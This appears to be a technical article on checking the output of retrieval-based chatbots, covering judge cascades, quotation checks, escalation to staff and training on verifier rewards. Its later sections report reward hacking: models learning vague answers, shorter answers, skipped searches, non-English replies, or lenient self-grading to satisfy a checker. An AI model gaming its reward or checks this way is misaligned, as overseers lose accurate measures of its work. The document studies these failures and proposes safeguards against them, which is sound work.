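A cascade can be more accurate than its more expensive judge only if the cheap verifier decides some cases itself and gets them right where the judge would have been wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch tested how often that happens when the cheap verifier is a decision model. A decision model is a classifier that reads a text and a question about it, then returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing text. LLM judges reason before they answer, so one might expect the two to make different mistakes.

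The study used two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three of the cheaper LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five graded the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, taken from seven human-graded benchmarks that the researchers divided into nine sets. The texts included chemistry answers, chatbots' health advice, English learners' essays and dialogue.

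The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long. Jev graded everything for about six cents in 29 seconds. The more expensive LLM judges weren't reliably more accurate. When they graded one criterion per call, Jev was significantly better in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly worse in 4. The Decider was better in 8 and worse in 5.

Yet the two kinds of judge made much the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about in each of the seven sets graded on a scale. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong grade in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these, or 96.0%. If the errors were independent, the expected figure would be about 50.3%, which is how often each judge gave the same wrong grade to other texts with the same criterion and human grade. This baseline therefore allows for a judge that is generally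 harsh. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Among the texts that several people graded, the graders disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors.

Because the mistakes overlapped so much, the cascades gained little accuracy. Each decision model's confidence helped identify its errors on most of the sets. But even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same texts they used for scoring, no cascade ending in one of these LLM judges beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. With thresholds chosen on separate texts, cascades that began with Jev did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets in the main test, by 0.1 to 7.3 points. With the vendors' more expensive judges, no cascade beat the best single judge from either price range by more than 1.7 points.

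The savings were much larger. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost. The number fell to four when the LLM judges graded the whole rubric in one call, which makes them cheaper. Cascades are mainly a way to save money. None of the benchmarks tests a RAG filter, where the verifier reads retrieved passages and decides whether to send an answer, so the shop can't assume the savings or the small gains will carry over.

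### What code can check

A second judge that reads the same passages adds another opinion but no new information. Code can add information, for example by confirming that a quotation appears in its source, which every judge might fail to check.

In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer 67 veterinary questions and quote a source for each claim, then searched the sources for those quotations. The table shows three of the models.

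| Model | Exact match on the cited lines | Also allowing "..." and other lines of the source | Also allowing formatting differences and faithful paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 97% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 95% | 99.3% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 42% | 60% | 86% |

Requiring an exact match would reject a fifth of GPT-5.4's quotations, although fewer than 1% seem to have been invented. The last column relies on an LLM classifier that was right on 89% of a hand-checked sample. A sensible rule is to ignore differences in spacing and punctuation, allow an ellipsis, and send anything still unmatched to a judge. The check can be worth running, because Mistral Small 4 invented 14% of its quotations.

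A real quotation may not support the claim attached to it. Veterinary students and practitioners checked 4,068 claims from answers whose quotations had passed the looser match, and judged almost half unsupported by the quotations. The quotations averaged only 128 characters, so other parts of the source may have supported some of those claims.

Code can also confirm that a citation points to a passage the system retrieved. Only 2% of Mistral's citations named a source that didn't exist, and the other models' rates were lower. Checking that the cited page is the current version is more useful for the shop. That would catch an old copy left in the search index, which every judge would otherwise accept, but not a page that nobody had updated.

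Matching text isn't enough to check a number, because "30 days" does appear in the shop's policy. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks figures from company accounts in three steps. A language model identifies the quantities, period and formula the question requires. Software then takes the values from the labelled data that companies file with regulators, and a solver tests whether the answer follows from them. If the software can't establish a value or formula, it gives no verdict.

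On 600 questions answered by Qwen3-30B, an LLM judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. VeriFin had no known false accepts in any of its 18 tests, although in two of them it accepted only ten answers. However, it rejected 63 of Qwen's correct answers, and on another set of 403 questions it gave no verdict on 80 of GPT-5.5's answers. It wrongly rejected some answers because it had misread the question, for example by checking a correct 2025 figure against 2026 data.

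The shop could keep its policy as a table with columns for goods, condition, remedy and days. The false promise becomes "headphones, opened, refund, 30", which matches no row. A model still has to extract those four items, and if it leaves out "opened", the code will approve the refund. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a safeguard against this kind of misreading. Two models must independently quote the same passage and number, and a third must extract the same number from the passage without being given their answer. Code does the arithmetic only after all three agree. *FinGround* (2026) treats missing evidence for a claim as a failed search that needs handling, and does not count the claim as supported.

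Rules that check whether a judge's output is consistent are riskier than rules that check facts. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, code changed a verdict to "not enough information" if, for example, the judge returned "supported" without marking any passage as supporting the claim. On real-world claims, these rules cut accuracy by six points, to 65%. In another set, the judge's explanation correctly refuted a claim about Labor Day, but its verdict field read "supported". The code detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Asking the judge again would have been better.

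### A fresh search

A separate search for evidence against the answer might find an exception that the first search missed. To check the promised refund, the shop could search for "opened headphones no refund" and "exceptions to 30-day returns".

The evidence for this is thin. *From RAG to RAG + RAV* (Erukude, 2026) describes a system that searches again for each claim, including on Wikipedia and the web, but gives no measurements. The system decides whether a claim has support mainly by how similar the claim and the evidence are in meaning. That is a poor test for the shop, because the false refund promise is very similar to the 30-day rule.

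*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* measured the effect of extra searching. When the collection held little besides the relevant evidence, one search found everything needed for 226 of 228 claims. Methods that chose whether to search again made two to nine times as many model calls with no consistent gain. When the system had to search full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of these methods recovered the loss. They all looked for missing facts, so the most promising kind of extra search, which deliberately looks for contrary evidence, remains untested.

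A fresh search should cover the shop's own current policies, because the open web would mostly return other shops' rules and possibly planted pages like the one about hot dogs. The shop should also limit the search to answers where a mistake is expensive, since searching again can turn a correct abstention into a wrong answer.

### A detector that reads internal states

In all four models that Rathmayr and colleagues tested, their probes detected unsupported answers better than the model's own stated verdict did. Better prompting would probably narrow the gap.

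A probe may catch errors in how judges get from the passages to a verdict. It can't catch errors caused by missing or outdated evidence, because it relies on the same passages. None of these studies measured how much a probe's errors overlap with those of a good LLM judge, and the experience with decision models suggests that a different design doesn't guarantee different errors.

The evidence is better for pairing a probe with a word-level detector. The probe was much stronger on summaries (AUROC 0.84 versus 0.75) and slightly weaker on descriptions of structured data, which may be why averaging their scores worked so well. Using the probe only when the detector was uncertain worked less well. It improved the ranking of answers but lowered the best achievable F1 by 0.03 to 0.04 compared with the detector alone, because no single threshold suited the mixture of two kinds of score. For a team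 that has the resources for both, running both on every answer is the better option.

### Escalating to people with a guaranteed agreement rate

A staff member who can look up the current policy, ask a colleague and recognise an odd reading of the rubric could catch any of these shared errors. It is hard to tell from the experiments how often staff would catch them, because most of the experiments use human labels to define errors. Human checkers are also imperfect. The veterinary experts agreed only moderately on whether quotations supported claims, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62.

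Staff time is limited, so the shop has to decide which verdicts to trust without review. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method for setting that threshold so that the judge agrees with people at a chosen rate on the cases it decides:

1. Have people label a few hundred cases, and have the judge give a verdict and a confidence for each.
2. Start with a very high confidence threshold. Among the labelled cases above it, count how often the judge disagrees with people.
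3. Calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, allowing for the small sample.
4. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop when the limit first exceeds the target, and keep the last threshold that met it.

Suppose the shop allows up to 10% disagreement and wants to be 90% sure of staying within that. At one threshold, the judge decides 200 labelled cases and disagrees with people on 12, or 6%. The upper confidence limit is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. At the next threshold, the judge decides 300 cases and disagrees on 24, or 8%. The upper limit is just over 10%, so the shop keeps the first threshold and sends all cases where the judge is less certain to a stronger judge or to staff.

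The method needs a useful measure of confidence, but judges are overconfident. Jung and colleagues therefore prompted each judge up to five times, using a different small set of example human verdicts each time, and averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4, this halved the gap between confidence and actual agreement with human verdicts.

One study tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on choosing the better of two summaries, with a target of 90% agreement. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the cascade met the target 91% of the time and decided 56% of the cases. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its stated confidence was at least 90% met the target only 42% of the time. Choosing a threshold from the labelled cases without the safety margin met it 48–79% of the time, depending on the judge. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) found that using confidence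 without adjustment never met an 85% target on two of its four datasets, and that a trained confidence estimate made the method more reliable.

The guarantee requires the labelled cases to resemble the live ones, though in one test it still held when different models had written the answers. It covers agreement with people, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns that such guarantees don't certify correctness. If the shop's labellers see only an outdated page, the method will guarantee agreement with their mistaken labels.

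Overall agreement is also the wrong target for a filter, because it can be high even when many bad answers pass. The shop should apply the procedure only to the answers the judge passes, and limit the share of those that are bad. For instance, it could require 95% of the answers it sends without review to be acceptable.

Staff will also get the hardest cases. In chat comparisons, people agreed with the majority verdict 90% of the time on cases the cascade decided, but only 82% of the time on cases it left undecided. If a shop expects its staff to settle disputed refunds consistently, it needs to give them the same rubric.

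### A design for the headphones system

The shop could run its checks in this order:

| Check | Runs on | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Code: the cited page is current, and the goods, remedy and days match the policy table | Every answer | Search again or write a new answer |
| Word-level detector | Answers that pass the code check | Reject clear failures |
| LLM judge with the five-question rubric | All remaining answers | Revise once, then send to staff |
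| Fresh search for exceptions | Promises of a refund, and abstentions | Send to staff with the new passage |
| Staff | Failed revisions, "cannot assess" verdicts, low-confidence passes and a small random sample of the rest | Correct the answer and record the fault |

The code check should stop the false promise of a refund. The judge has to catch "You have 14 days" and "Our policy doesn't cover opened headphones", since an abstention contains no figures to match and the detector can't detect omissions. The detector may therefore reject an answer without the judge, but never pass one. The fresh search uses different passages, which gives the system a second chance to catch the wrong abstention. The random sample is the only way for staff to find errors that every check missed.

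The shop should then test whether each check is worth keeping. It can run all of them on the same labelled answers, including those that an earlier check would have stopped, and count what each one adds. Suppose that 720 good answers and 40 bad ones out of 1,000 remain after the first three checks. The shop is considering a fresh search at 5 cents per answer or a second judge at 3 cents. A false accept costs $20 and a false reject costs $2.

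| Added check | Bad answers stopped | Good answers lost | Running cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh search | 15 of 40 | 20 of 720 | $38 | $222 |
| Second judge | 4 of 40 | 30 of 720 | $23 | −$3 |

The second judge might reject 85% of bad answers when tested alone, but here it adds almost nothing because the first judge has already stopped most of the same ones. With only 40 bad answers left, the true share that the second judge stops could plausibly be from 3% to 24%, and at 24% it would gain the shop about $100. The fresh search would still be worth having at the low end of its range. The shop should label more of the bad answers that get through before it rules out the second judge.

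If two checks catch the same errors, whichever the shop adds second will look useless. The shop should therefore also remove each check in turn from the full system and count how many more bad answers get through. If removing a check makes no difference, the shop can drop it. It should drop the most expensive of these first and repeat the test after each removal, because a remaining check may now be the only one that catches certain errors.

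## Training the answering model on the verifier's scores

All the checks so far act on finished answers. A shop that runs its own model can also train it on a verifier's scores, so that it writes fewer bad answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each training question, the verifier scores them, and an update makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

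### Why a measured error rate stops holding

Training on the verifier's scores moves the chatbot's answers towards whatever the verifier passes, so error rates measured before training may not hold afterwards. They should still hold from one week to the next if the verifier is used only as a filter, because filtering doesn't change the answers the chatbot produces.

Suppose the shop's verifier passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. The 30% is an average. The verifier catches nearly all ordinary errors but always passes a vague line such as "You can return items in line with our policy." Here are invented figures per 100 answers:

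| | Written before training | Passed | Written after training | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 80 | 72 | 60 | 54 |
| Ordinary errors | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The vague line | 5 | 5 | 38 | 38 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 100 | 92 |

The vague line earns the reward every time and a good answer only 90% of the time, so training favours the vague line even over good answers. The pass rate rises from 78% to 92%, while the share of good answers falls from 80% to 60%. The false-accept rate rises from 30% to 95%, although the verifier has not changed. If the shop corrected the new pass rate using the old error rates, it would estimate that 103% of answers were acceptable, which is impossible.

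Sending the highest-scoring of several drafts exploits the same weakness, but only among drafts the chatbot already writes. Training makes drafts that exploit the weakness more common, and the next update starts from the changed model. Using the same verifier to filter answers after training would barely help, since it now passes 38 of the 40 bad answers.

### Rewarding a match with a known answer

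The simplest reward is 1 if the answer matches a reference and 0 if it doesn't. It takes almost no compute, but exact matching rejects many correct answers. *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "United States" failing because the reference was "American". *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule as a baseline, accepting any answer that contains the reference. Under that rule, "You have 14 or 30 days" would earn the full reward if the reference were "30 days".

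Neither rule depends on how the model reached its answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined search models trained with rewards for correct final answers but not for faithful reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the reasoning after each search was grounded in the text the search had returned. On HotpotQA, the reasoning passed 56% of the time for Search-R1 and 59% for ReSearch.

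Answer accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of faithfulness. Two versions of Search-R1 answered 48.0% and 48.8% of Natural Questions correctly, but the first version's reasoning passed the check 69% of the time and the second's only 24%. If a shop changes its policy, a model that ignores the passages may give customers the old one. When Xu, Wu and colleagues added rewards for faithful reasoning, the grounding score rose by around 14% and accuracy also improved.

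Tan and colleagues test a citation reward based on the share of supporting passages whose labels appear in the answer. It has no penalty for extra citations, so an answer that cites every passage gets the full reward.

### Checking the decision to abstain first

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, turn an order of checks into a reward. The model has to declare whether the passages are sufficient. If they are, it quotes the key evidence and answers. If they aren't, it says so, and it may add a guess that earns nothing. The rewards are:

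- 0 for an invalid format
- 0.5 for a valid format but the wrong decision
- 1.5 for correctly declaring the evidence insufficient
- 1.5 + α × evidence score + β × answer score for correctly deciding to answer

The two scores measure how much the quoted evidence and the answer overlap with the annotated ones, and α and β are weights. If the 14-day rule is missing from the context and the chatbot answers anyway, it gets 0.5 however good the answer sounds.

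To build the training data, Zhao and colleagues ran several retrievers on each question. They made sure the key passage was present in half of the cases and replaced it with a distractor in the rest. The table shows the share of questions that Qwen3-4B handled correctly before and after training. QASPER contains questions about research papers.

| | Evidence present | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
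| HotpotQA, before | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| HotpotQA, after | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| QASPER, before | 78.8% | 42.2% |
| QASPER, after | 74.3% | 74.9% |

On QASPER, the model got much better at abstaining and somewhat worse at answering. That is a good tradeoff for most teams, though the results come from a single training run. A competing method, ARENA, uses a reward that doesn't account for missing evidence. The same model trained with ARENA correctly handled only 38.7% of the HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, well below the untrained model.

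Small changes to the reward can harm a model in ways that answer accuracy doesn't measure. When Zhao and colleagues required quoted evidence to match exactly instead of rewarding overlap, accuracy on answerable HotpotQA questions went from 91.6% to 92.6%, but the evidence score fell from 70 to 22. A model rarely copies a whole evidence passage exactly, so it received almost no reward for quotations that were nearly right.

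### Rewarding answers that depend on the context

CTRL-RAG uses the same idea as the context-removal detectors. It compares the probability of an answer with and without the passage that matters most to it:

gap = log probability with all passages − log probability without the most important supporting passage

reward = gap / √(number of tokens), or 0 if the gap is below a threshold

Dividing the gap by the square root of the answer's length is meant to stop padding. Suppose a 16-token answer has a gap of 32, and a 64-token version that repeats itself has a gap of 48. The raw gap favours the padded version, but after the division the shorter answer scores 8 and the padded one 6. When Tan and colleagues left out the correction, the model learned to write repetitive answers that ran to the maximum length. Dividing by the number of tokens instead of its square root hindered learning.

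As with the detectors, a large gap doesn't show that the passage supports the answer. Tan and colleagues therefore rescale the reward to between 0 and 1 and, in their combined version, set it to 0 if the answer doesn't contain the reference. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. The faithfulness test, PRGB, uses placeholders to stop the model from answering from memory.

| Reward | Average accuracy on seven test sets | Faithfulness test |
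|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 81.6% | 84.7% |
| Correct answer | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Citations | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| Correct answer and citations | 83.9% | 86.6% |
| Likelihood gap | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| Likelihood gap × correct answer | 85.0% | 89.4% |

The last reward beat the mix of correctness and citations by a modest but consistent 0.7 to 1.9 points of average accuracy across two models, with and without reasoning. The reward requires annotations of which passages support each answer, and extra runs of the model to compute the probabilities. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it may penalise a correct answer that contradicts a mistaken document. It could therefore train the shop's chatbot to follow an outdated help page.

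### Grading against a list of facts

Longer answers rarely have a single reference to match. Ma and colleagues propose a reward based on the nugget lists described earlier:

reward = sum of (weight × grade) / sum of weights

A vital fact has a weight of 1, and a merely useful one has a weight of 0.5. The grade is 1 if the answer contains the fact, 0.5 if it contains only part of it, and 0 if it doesn't contain it.

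Training needs a huge number of grades, so a large judge would be slow and expensive. Ma and colleagues trained Search-Gen-V, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, to copy a larger model's grades. Its F1 score was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the same model before training and 0.74 for a model with 235 billion parameters. These scores measure agreement with the larger model's labels, and people checked only some of those labels.

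For short answers, exact matching had a higher F1 than Search-Gen-V (0.82 compared with 0.77). Using Search-Gen-V only on the answers that exact matching had rejected gave an F1 of 0.94 with very little compute.

Ma and colleagues describe the reward as resistant to shortcuts, but they hadn't yet trained an answering model on it. I see two ways a model could exploit it. It could invent a prepaid label, because the formula deducts nothing for that. It could also add paragraphs, which can raise the score but never lower it because each fact keeps its best grade from any paragraph.

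### A medical model that learned shortcuts

The clearest warning comes from Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,513 medical questions. The model could search medical literature and call a checker before answering. Its reward was

reward = base score × (1 + support score) − format penalty

The base score depended mainly on matching a reference answer. For the support score, the checker marked each claim as supported (+1), neutral (0) or contradicted (−1.5), and software averaged these marks, weighted by the checker's confidence. The table compares four checkers. BERTScore measures how similar the answers are in meaning to physicians' answers. The untrained model scored 0.538.

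| Checker | Claims supported | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, scoring by word probabilities | 0% | 0.599 |
| A small classifier trained on clinical text | 54% | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o-mini to split the claims, Meditron to score them | 76% | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o-mini for both | 86% | 0.591 |

Meditron marked more than 97% of claims neutral, partly because the system cut the evidence to 256 tokens. Its support score was therefore always close to zero, and the answering model learned nothing from it. Raising the evidence limit to 768 tokens increased the support rate from 0% to 36%.

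GPT-4o-mini seemed to give the best signal, but the model found ways to satisfy it without answering better. Ji and colleagues blocked each shortcut and another appeared:

| Change to the training | What happened |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as the checker | Average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters |
| Penalty for very short answers | Length recovered to 216 characters, but 98% of answers involved no search |
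| Small bonus for searching | Searches returned, but length fell to 141 characters |
| Limits on searches and turns | 64% of answers were in Chinese, although the training data was in English |
| Instruction to answer in English | The Chinese answers disappeared |

A short answer has fewer claims that the checker could mark as contradicted. Answering in Chinese probably helped because the checker's prompt was written for English. After all these repairs, the BERTScore was 0.601, no better than with the small classifier.

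Ji and colleagues saw the problem, which the reward didn't show, by plotting answer length, searches per answer and the share of outputs with non-English text alongside the checker's reward. In the run without repairs, the reward levelled off around step 50, length collapsed around step 60, searches dropped around step 110 and other languages appeared around step 140. This doesn't quite fit the table, in which the later shortcuts appear only after repairs, so the exact sequence is uncertain.

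Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal is safer than a strong one, but their evidence is weak. They ran each set-up once, so the gap between 0.600 and 0.591 could be noise. The paper is also inconsistent about whether GPT-4o-mini or each model's own checker produced the support rates. With a different model, Qwen3-4B, the small classifier marked 85% of claims as supported and none of these shortcuts appeared. The safer conclusion is that you can't tell from a checker's accuracy on a test set what a model will learn from it.

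### When a checklist reduces noise

A judge's random errors make the reward noisy, and a checklist can help by averaging several verdicts. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, work out by how much. If every item is equally noisy and every pair of items has the same correlation between errors, their formula becomes

variance of the average = (variance of one item / K) × (1 + (K − 1) × correlation)

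where K is the number of items. With five items and independent errors, the variance falls to 20% of a single item's. With a correlation of 0.39, the planning figure used earlier for pairs of judges, it falls only to 51%. With a correlation of 1, it doesn't fall at all.

Errors on different items in a shop's rubric could easily be correlated. A judge that wrongly applies the 30-day rule to opened headphones may mark the false promise both as supported and as giving the right time limit.

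Averaging also gives partial credit, which can hide a serious fault, as a rubric total can. Adding more items doesn't remove that bias. Dash and colleagues tested the trade-off by training a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions that code could check. The model scored 73.9% before training.

| Judge used for the reward | One verdict on the whole answer | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8% | 84.2% |
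| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The checklist helped with the weaker judge but made little difference with the stronger one. Checklist quality also mattered with the weaker judge, where checklists from DeepSeek-R1 led to 82.4% after 200 steps, compared with 75.1% for checklists from the model being trained. These experiments did not involve retrieved documents.

A less noisy reward can still teach the answering model the wrong behavior. Random errors in the verifier's scores mostly slow training, but if the verifier has a consistent error, such as always passing vague statements, training reinforces the answers it wrongly passes. Averaging scores reduces only the random errors.

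### Safeguards during training

**The shop should keep a separate verifier for evaluation** and never use its scores in the reward. If the shop repeatedly uses those scores to choose which version of the chatbot to keep, they gradually become a target too. Dash and colleagues show the extreme case, in which one model both wrote and graded the answers. It could raise its reward by grading more leniently, and its true score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The shop should also measure how many errors the separate verifier shares with the one used for training.

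**Labelling fresh answers.** Dash and colleagues point out that a verifier can be well calibrated on a held-out set and still be wrong about what the current model writes. In their self-grading set-up, training the grader on labelled examples and the model's recent answers, with a penalty for lenient grading, brought the score to 77.0%. The recent answers had automatic labels, which can repeat the grader's mistakes, so a shop should have people label some. A small sample is enough to spot a collapse. In the example with the vague line, 50 passed answers would contain about 4 bad ones before training and about 21 after.

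It helps to track the chatbot's behaviour as well as its scores, by running every saved version on the same questions and recording answer length, searches per question, language and abstentions. It also helps to count abstentions separately for questions the documents can and can't answer. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, one method trained Qwen3-4B to abstain on 97% of the HotpotQA questions that lacked evidence, but the model answered only 11% of the others correctly.

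It helps to set limits for these measures before training starts, and to pause and read the answers when one is crossed. Shorter answers, for example, may be better. If they aren't, it's safer to go back to the last good version and correct the reward before continuing, because penalizing one symptom may just lead the model to another shortcut.
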